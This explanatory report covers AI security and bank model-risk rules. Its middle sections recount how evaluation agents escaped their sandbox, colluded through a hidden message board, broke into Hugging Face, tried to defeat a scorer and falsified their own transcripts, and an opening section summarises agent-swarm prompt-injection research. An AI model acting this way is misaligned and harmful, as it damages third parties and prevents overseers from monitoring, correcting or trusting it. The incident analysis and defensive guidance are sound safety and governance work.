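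In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test with a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents that worked in teams and shared notes. The agents had 320 attempts in total to make a model perform an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

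| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. A model that passes today's test may therefore fail once attackers have better models, even if the tested model stays the same. The 66% figure comes from only 100 scenarios, so its margin of error is about 9 points.

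The test may overstate how well the attacks would work in practice. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's defences outside the model, and they chose harmless actions, whereas a model might refuse harmful ones. In a smaller test with those defences on and a weaker attacker, 6 of 80 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts each. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on making the model itself more resistant.

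Defences outside the model have done better, though in weaker tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check written in ordinary code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the operator knows exactly which text must stay secret, as with a password, but a company cannot list every confidential fact in its emails.

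*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, a defence that limits the tools an agent can use, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. The paper warns that the adaptive result comes from a single weak attack on one weak model, so the low figure may reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the defence.

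Limits on tools also cannot stop an agent from giving a misleading answer, which is all a company needs if it wants an assistant to recommend its products. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 8% of tasks when they had to change something in an application, and on 41% when they only had to change the agent's answer. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 29% and 81%.

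## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation

Limits on an agent's tools only help if the agent cannot get around them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person directed the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test, and they tampered with the systems running the test and with some records of their own actions.

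Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices.

### The test and its isolation

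OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It switches off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it can measure the most a model can do.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents. But the agents could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. The store could fetch files from outside that network, and agents found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. Because many sandboxes used the same store, agents could also leave messages there for one another.

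### How the break-in unfolded

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other notes in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the store. An alert leads staff to the run, but they decide not to stop it |
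| 4–7 July | The store fails under the agents' traffic. OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
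| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis, so it turned to the model GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert came two days later, about eight days after its agents had first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

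The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took credentials and some private data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored in OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counted about 1,200 of them on the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

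### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators learned about the agents' aims mostly from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Many of the agents had concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible. They then looked for a way to cheat, and found that they could calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. This took them less than four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint findings.

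The benchmark's published paper led the agents to expect a second check beyond the flag itself, in which a model would read each agent's transcript (the log of its reasoning and actions) and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The agents did not know this and spent days working to defeat the check.

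METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They hoped to find records of earlier test runs there. This differs from the first accounts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find solutions online.

METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled their motives. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives are hard to separate, because a record of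 an earlier run could reveal both an answer and how the scorer treated it. The two motives would be tied if about 15 of the 60 agents labelled as mainly interested in the scorer were mainly interested in solutions or records.

A better argument for METR's conclusion is that agents that could already calculate the flag, and thought their task was impossible, had little use for an answer key. Their interest in the scorer is therefore well established, but how much it mattered compared with other motives is not. Locking away the answers would have done little to prevent the break-in, because the agents already had them. OpenAI also needed to protect the scorer, the target programs and the transcripts.

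### Which scores remained usable

OpenAI's report does not say which ExploitGym scores OpenAI still relies on. METR did not examine the agents' final submissions. A large group of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably before submitting anything.

Any correct flag counted as a pass, so a pass did not prove that the agent had broken into the program. Suppose a model can honestly solve 450 of the 898 tasks, a score of 50%. If its agents submit calculated flags for a quarter of the other 448, the score rises to 63%. The score can also be too low, which is worse for a test meant to reveal dangerous abilities. Some agents deliberately risked crashing their own runs so that others could learn from the result. If the model failed 45 of the tasks it could have solved because of this, its score would fall from 50% to 45%.

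OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This does not rule out that agents submitted calculated flags on other tasks, since any task on which they did so would have counted as solved, even if it was impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible by the intended route. If they are right, models have passed at least 70 tasks that they could not have solved as intended. Some agents may have found another weakness in the program, some may have cheated, or the estimate may be too high.

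A score is also supposed to measure what one agent can do alone. The agents used the message board to share tools and results and hand off unfinished work, and METR thinks they reached several milestones that a single agent could not have. A pass might therefore reflect the work of dozens of agents.

The integrity of the target programs was also in doubt. From 9 July, agents placed an altered copy of a target in the package store under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test used it. On 19 July, agents took control of the connections to a live test target. An agent captured a flag 34 minutes later, and OpenAI's timeline lists the task as solved in the intended way.

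The problem probably extends beyond the agents on the board. The part of the store that held the board also contained about 18.8 million entries that were not messages. METR estimates from a sample that over 90% of these entries came from agents cheating on hacking tasks.

OpenAI could get usable scores by discarding these runs and repeating the test in a clean environment, with flags that nobody can calculate. It could also include a few tasks that it has proved impossible, so that a pass on one would immediately reveal cheating, much as a known-answer input reveals altered weights. Until then, the break-in is better evidence of what these models can do together than any score.

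### Whether the transcripts can be trusted

The agents expected a model to read their transcripts, so many of them worked on ways to falsify the logs. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the 1,300 it studied, in which the log did not match what had happened. All 96 were small, obvious tests of falsification. METR's search missed at least one known case, and a skilful forgery would be harder to find than these tests.

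OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found falsified output in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if the graders and monitors see logs other than those transcripts, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

METR did not learn until its third visit that the falsification had worked. Until then it had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. To check the final set for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, which shows that little was missing. The integrity of the message board is less certain, because agents had administrator control of the message store on 13 July and again on 19 July, before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that agents edited them but cannot rule it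 out.

There was too much text for three people to read, so METR did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Relying on a model that was itself under investigation exposed the analysis to a common-cause failure.

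### Whether hosted models or datasets changed

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the applications it hosts. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data.

The agents had the access needed to alter hosted files, because the 14 credentials they found belonged to accounts that could write to the site. A change made with a valid credential also looks like the user's own work. The agents uploaded malicious datasets and stored stolen data in a public dataset repository. They also modified a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face's statement can therefore only mean that it found no changes to the files that other people rely on.

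A bank that uses a model from the site can check whether the model has changed if it kept a copy or a hash from before the attack. The copy or hash is safest if it dates from before 26 May, when agents in a separate OpenAI training run first used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. A bank that first downloaded the model in July needs a hash or signature that the developer published outside Hugging Face.

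The evidence for the site as a whole is the log of the agents' actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's later timeline to 17,613 actions. That total covers only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and the agents had full control of some of the machines it recovered them from. OpenAI holds a second record, its transcripts, which an investigator could search for changes to hosted models. METR did not assess the extent of the damage because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

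### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes and shut down the research model. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and another around the cluster. The two layers are independent, and each is meant to hold if the other fails.

It also extended automated chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. Staff receive serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when an alert worked but the people who received it let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals.

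OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans and METR found no attempts to disguise their reasoning. The monitoring would be much less effective against a model that had learned to hide its intentions.

OpenAI is adding penalties for unsafe behaviour to its training, along with thresholds at which staff must intervene. It had found that some earlier runs rewarded cheating. In one, an agent meant to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a good score, which made such behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. The faulty test environment had therefore shaped the model before OpenAI used a similar environment to measure it.

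OpenAI also reports that its agents attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses for customers. The result is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident. As the previous section showed, a system prompt influences a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee it.

### A containment failure, a misaligned objective, or both

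One reading is that the sandbox was at fault, because better isolation would have kept Hugging Face safe regardless of the agents' goals. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the package store, and it resumed testing on 7 July with a rebuilt version of it. Agents reached the internet again about three hours after the first of the new runs that METR studied.

Another reading is that the agents had the wrong objective: to get a passing score by any means. They had been told to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Pursuing a passing score by any means need not involve any wish to do harm. A Hugging Face employee who studied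 the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The evidence supports both readings, because the break-in would have been prevented either by agents that didn't exploit flaws in their sandbox or by a sandbox secure enough to contain these agents. OpenAI accepts both readings but describes the incident as an outlier from a rare combination of events. Impossible tasks and shared services are not especially rare, however. The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

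If the problem was only containment, whoever has the most secure facility should run dangerous tests, whether that is the developer or a specialist. Moving the tests elsewhere does not guarantee containment. Dubach mentions other incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, though OpenAI says these were separate.

If the objective was also wrong, a secure facility is not enough, and evaluators also need to find out how training produced the behaviour. Only the developer has the training records and chains of thought, so evaluators would have to work inside the company or get full access to its data. The developer should not be the only one to investigate, because it benefits from an explanation that makes the problem look minor.

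METR's investigation shows how hard it is to be independent under these conditions. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. But OpenAI set the dates, agreed the list of questions, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could not run the research model, and the agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text.

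A developer could still run its own tests if it gave up control over the evidence. An outside body could hold the flags and the scorer, receive a copy of every log as the agents produce it, and have the power to stop a run. Agents that took over the test environment would then be unable to reach the records of what they had done, and the developer could not decide alone which records an investigator sees.

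## Where bank guidance, NIST and the EU AI Act place security

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI largely decided for itself which safeguards to add. A bank has less freedom, because supervisors examine how it manages its models. Their focus depends partly on whether they treat security as something the other controls depend on or as one consideration among several.

### US model guidance before April 2026

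From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on bank models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The letter shaped what banks call model risk management. Under it, regulators expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, have people independent of the developers validate them, compare predictions with outcomes, and review each model at least once a year. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), the letter had no size threshold.

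SR 11-7 was mainly about honest mistakes, such as making a bad assumption or using a model for the wrong purpose. But it also called for banks to control changes to model code, so that only approved people could alter it and auditors could trace every change. Although that passage was about quality control, it would have applied to an insider who removed the noise from the bank's private training program.

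### What replaced it

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as letter SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the matching *Model Risk Management* (2026) as Bulletin 2026-13. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance is narrower. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they generally exclude smaller banks unless their models are unusually numerous or complex. How closely a bank oversees a model depends on the model's materiality, which is determined by its purpose and how much business relies on it. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it and monitor whether its importance changes. The guidance also drops the annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model.

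The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The agencies will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's credit model is in scope because its weights are based on statistical theory, and at a large lender the model would almost certainly be material.

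The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains nothing about security, access to data or weights, unauthorised changes, or deliberate manipulation. Under it, banks should assess the quality and relevance of data, including data from vendors, but it does not cover checking whether someone has falsified the data. Its warning that a sound model can be "misapplied or misused" refers, in context, to using the model for the wrong purpose. It has no counterpart to the 2011 guidance's passage on who may change model code.

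The bank guidance comes closest to a security provision in its advice on aggregate risk. The agencies ask banks to consider shared data, assumptions and other factors that could harm several models at once. They apply this idea of common-cause failure to groups of models, but not to several checks on one model that all rely on the same evidence.

Banks still have to deal with security, because other specialists examine it. In 2023 the OCC released separate procedures for cybersecurity examinations, aligned with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, according to the community bankers' association (ICBA, *OCC Releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program*, 2023). The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) also treats cybersecurity separately from model risk. Separate federal standards have long required banks to protect customer records against tampering.

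This division of labour makes sense for most threats, but both groups could miss a loan broker who sends the bank false records. The broker never breaks into a computer, so a cybersecurity examiner may find nothing wrong. A model validator may check that the records are complete and representative without asking whether the borrowers exist.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC addressed the excluded technologies in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence" after an executive order. Cybersecurity is one of the framework's sixteen components, which are grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

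The cybersecurity component is much more specific than anything in SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists access management, data and model integrity, secure development, monitoring, incident response and recovery. The OCC also suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could exploit. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the threats the OCC names are prompt injection, data and model poisoning, leaks of sensitive information, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers.

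The OCC recognises that ordinary validation may not be enough for systems that change often or answer similar prompts differently. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC encourages tests with adversarial inputs. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also lists "red team" exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and the use of one language model to judge another. Using a model as a judge needs care, since METR could not rule out that the model it used to analyse the Hugging Face attack had lied.

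Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's concern that one-time validation can miss later changes to prompts or a vendor's model. A bank relying on such validation could easily have missed Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak.

The resilience provisions are based on the observation that an AI system can keep running normally while doing the wrong thing. For instance, an outage alarm would not have detected Grok's altered prompt, because Grok kept answering. The OCC therefore points examiners to rate limits, circuit breakers that halt an agent automatically, and ways for staff to shut it down. For more consequential systems, a bank may also document and test how it would contain a failure, continue operating by other means, recover, and compensate customers.

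### One component among sixteen

The OCC places cybersecurity under both control and resilience. Its assurance pillar, meant to provide evidence that controls work, consists of testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. An examiner who followed this grouping could review a bank's test results without asking who could edit them. The examiner is free to ask, but the structure does not make the other components depend on the answer.

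The OCC also tells examiners that they "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category". It reasons that AI introduces or changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. Poisoned training data, for example, could cause bad loans, unlawful discrimination and a leak of customer records, and the bank already has staff responsible for each. But each team may see only its own share of the damage and treat it as minor. The OCC hopes the framework will help banks trace how AI affects several kinds of risk, but it does not ask them to add up the effects.

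Coverage is a bigger problem for the bank's credit model, which is a weighted sum. The OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI and leaves other models to Bulletin 2026-13, which does not mention poisoning. If the bank replaced the weighted sum with an AI agent that decided applications in real time, the agent would match one of the OCC's examples of the highest risk tier, and examiners would use a guide that mentions poisoning. The same false records could cause either system to refuse the same applicants.

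The framework imposes no duties on banks either. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

### NIST's choice of validity as the base

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for voluntary use in any industry. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

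- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

In NIST's diagram of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and "accountable and transparent" is a bar alongside them all. "Secure and resilient" is one of the five blocks that rest on the base. NIST defines a secure system as one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns.

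There is a good argument for putting validity before security, because validity is the purpose and security helps to preserve it. A model that cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones is useless however well the bank protects it, while an unprotected model can work well if nobody attacks it.

The order changes when the bank needs evidence, because it has to infer validity from tests and must establish integrity before relying on them. NIST's pyramid for differential privacy shows this dependence on security, but NIST's 2023 diagram does not.

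NIST has since begun more detailed work on security. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft covers three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the integrity of the bank's model. Because the OCC had aligned its cybersecurity examinations with the same framework, a final profile could lead examiners who now concentrate on networks and accounts to look at training data and weights as well.

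The other project is a set of control overlays. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems, and an overlay selects and adapts the ones that suit a particular use. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and the work of AI developers. The predictive AI overlay would fit the credit model best, and NIST issued an early outline of it for discussion in January 2026.

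### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, for example through backup systems. Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

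Article 15 of the EU AI Act formally treats security as one of three parallel requirements. But it also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This comes close to treating security as a foundation, because a provider that must maintain its system's declared accuracy must also defend it against attack. Article 15 does not make the same connection for fairness or privacy, which the Act and other EU laws cover separately.

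Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several types of attack:

| Term in Article 15 | Target | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | False records from a loan broker |
| Model poisoning | Pretrained components used in training | A downloaded model with data traps |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs | Applicants who shade each feature |
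| Confidentiality attacks | Private information | Membership inference |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model itself | Not specified |

Bit flips in memory are not on the list, but the general duty to resist tampering would cover them. Falsified test evidence is harder to bring under that duty because it changes neither the system's outputs nor its performance. The reference to third parties may also exclude the employee who changed Grok's prompt, and it clearly excludes an insurer that builds a model to deceive its own auditor. Other parts of the Act, such as those on data governance and quality management, would have to address these cases.

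The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A lender could argue that a simple weighted sum is not an "AI system" under the Act's definition, but would be unwise to rely on that. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to explain terms such as "appropriate level" were not ready.

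A system in service before Article 15 starts to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without having to comply with the article.

### The credit model after suspected poisoning

Suppose a former employee of the broker tells the bank that the broker invented its records, which make up one in eleven of the records the bank used. The false records are in both the training set and the test set, so the model's measured accuracy is still 85.5% and no alarm has gone off.

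| | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | NIST framework | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to the credit model | Yes, mainly at large banks | Mainly if it is generative or agentic | Yes, if the bank adopts it | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Names data poisoning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place of security | Not mentioned | One of sixteen components | One of seven characteristics | Beside accuracy and robustness |
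| Legal force | None | None | None | Binding, with fines |

Under SR 26-2, a bank considers adjusting or rebuilding a model when performance deviates meaningfully from expectations. Here the recorded performance has not deviated, so that provision does not apply. A careful validator would still investigate, since the guidance asks for a critical assessment of data quality. But if the bank did nothing, an examiner could not criticise it merely for departing from the guidance and would need to find a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

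The OCC's framework would be more useful if the model were an AI agent. An examiner could ask where the records came from, how the bank protects the integrity of its data, whether it can suspend the agent and keep the relevant logs, and how it would find the affected customers. The framework would not require the bank to take any of these measures, but existing law would still apply. If the false records had made the model discriminate, the bank could be liable under fair-lending law.

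A bank that follows NIST's framework would reassess the model's security and then its validity, record the results, and decide whether to take the model out of service. Under the framework, organisations should assign responsibility for that last decision in advance. The framework includes no method for separating false records from real ones. The overlay for predictive AI is meant to supply more specific controls.

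Under the AI Act, the bank would count as the provider because it built the model for its own use. From December 2027, it would need measures against poisoning in place before the tip arrived, unless it could show they were not appropriate. If it then had reason to think the model no longer met the requirements, it would have to correct or disable the model immediately. It would also generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, which includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination law. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

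None of these documents specifies which records to recheck or how to test the model on clean records. The bank decides, in its own risk programme, which technical controls could meet the duties.

### The case for flexible guidance

Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, argued that the old guidance, SR 11-7, predated generative AI and that applying it had created uncertainty and hurt banks' ability to innovate, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). He represents the industry that has to comply, and the article includes no figures to support his claim. Still, reviewing every model annually takes specialists' time, and a bank might protect its customers better by using that time on the few models that decide loans.

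A more persuasive argument is that attacks change faster than rules. NVIDIA's advice on Rowhammer was out of date after about a year. If a regulation had required error-correcting memory as the defence, a bank could have complied fully and still been exposed. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly, which is much easier than amending a law. The EU's postponement also shows that legislators can adopt duties before anyone has agreed how to meet them.

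### The case for binding duties

A bank does not bear the whole cost of a compromised model, so it may spend too little on preventing one. Suppose protecting its data, weights and test records would cost $500,000 a year. Without that protection, there is a 2% chance each year of a compromise that would cost the bank $5 million and the applicants it wrongly refuses $40 million. The bank's expected annual loss is $100,000, so the protection does not pay for itself. The combined expected loss to the bank and applicants is $900,000, which would justify the protection. Liability under fair-lending law shifts some of the applicants' losses to the bank, but only if someone discovers the discrimination, and the compromise may have corrupted the evidence of it.

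US examiners have limited means to correct this before harm occurs. Their formal tool is a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that a bank fix a problem. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that, under OCC and FDIC standards in effect since 2 November 2026, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Thirty fraudulent loans of $20,000 each come to $600,000, or 0.002% of the assets of a $30 billion bank. An examiner who found that anyone in the lending department could edit the test records might therefore struggle to show that the weakness was financially material.

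A binding duty need not prescribe particular technology. Article 15 requires a result and lets the provider choose measures that suit the risk, so it would not have forced banks to use error-correcting memory. But this flexibility makes the duty vague, and a bank and a regulator can disagree about what is "appropriate" until standards or court decisions settle it.

Enforcement also depends on what regulators can see. For credit scoring, the AI Act lets the provider assess the system itself before it goes into service, without an outside auditor. A bank that unknowingly tested its model on poisoned records could declare 85.5% accuracy and believe it had complied. Regulators can demand the documents and data later, but they would need a reason to do so.

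## Organising risk management around security

Because regulators leave the technical details to the bank, it needs a programme of its own. For the credit model, this could have seven steps:

1. List what each risk control depends on.
2. Name the people who could attack the model and what each of them can reach.
3. Protect the data, code, weights, instructions and test records.
4. Tie every approval to exact versions of these.
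5. Give building, changing and approving a model to different people.
6. Monitor for manipulation as well as drift.
7. After a breach, revalidate, which means repeating the tests that supported an approval if something they depended on has changed.

### What each control depends on

The list should also record what each control can tolerate, because that tells the bank which results it can keep after a breach.

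| Control | Depends on | Still works despite |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Features and outcomes in the test records | False training records, whose overall effect it measures |
| SPD | Features and group labels in the test records | False outcomes |
| EOD | Features, group labels and outcomes in the test records | False training records |
| Differential privacy | Training code, random numbers and a limit on records per customer | False training records |
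| Drift index | Stored reference, live logs and alarm level | Later changes to the training or test records |

The first four also assume that the model in service is the one the bank tested or trained.

Because three of the five controls use the same test records, the bank should guard the file that holds them at least as closely as the training data. The developers should not be able to write to this file, and they should be able to read it only after they have finished the model.

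### Who could attack, and what they can reach

| Person | Can alter | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own application | Income and debt figures from another source |
| Loan broker | The records they supply | Checks that the borrowers exist, and a cap on records from one source |
| Data contractor | Stored records | Signed copies that the contractor cannot change |
| Developer | Code, settings and random numbers | Review by a second person, and a test set that someone else draws |
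| Administrator | Almost everything, including logs | Copies on a system run by somebody else |
| Software supplier | Components the bank installs | Signed versions, and the bank's own tests |

Capping each broker's share of the training records limits the damage even if the checks fail. With a 5% cap, one dishonest broker has a poisoning budget of at most 5/95, or about 0.053. The largest effects in Chan and Tong's experiments needed a budget of 1.

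The bank should then look for people who appear in several rows. An employee who can change training data, change test records and approve models can poison a model, hide the damage and approve the result. If the bank removes any one of these permissions, the employee would need an accomplice.

The credit model has no written instructions, but the assistant that summarises business plans has a system prompt. The bank should store and review that prompt as it does code.

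An approval should list the exact weights, code, training data, test records and cut-off that the validator examined, because an approval of "the credit model" is too vague to enforce. The lending software should run only approved combinations of these. If someone lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45, the approval no longer applies, even though the weights are the same.

### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

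Hashes are a practical way to identify exact file versions, but an intruder who can replace both the file and its recorded hash will go unnoticed. A digital signature solves this because the intruder would also need the signer's secret key.

Most models consist of several files. If each file is signed separately, an intruder could combine model 8's weights with model 7's cut-off, and both signatures would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing specification avoids this problem by listing the hash of every file and putting one signature on the whole list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard for models of any format and size. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the user signs a language model and deletes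 its configuration file, and the signature check then fails.

The signer can use an ordinary secret key or log in to an online account. If the signer logs in, a certificate ties the signature to the account, and a public log records the signature. The organisation then has no long-lived key to guard, and it can search the log for signatures it did not make. However, someone who takes over the account can sign files in the organisation's name.

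Signing matters most when a model changes hands. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the one that deploys it. NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the model-signing specification, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write it.

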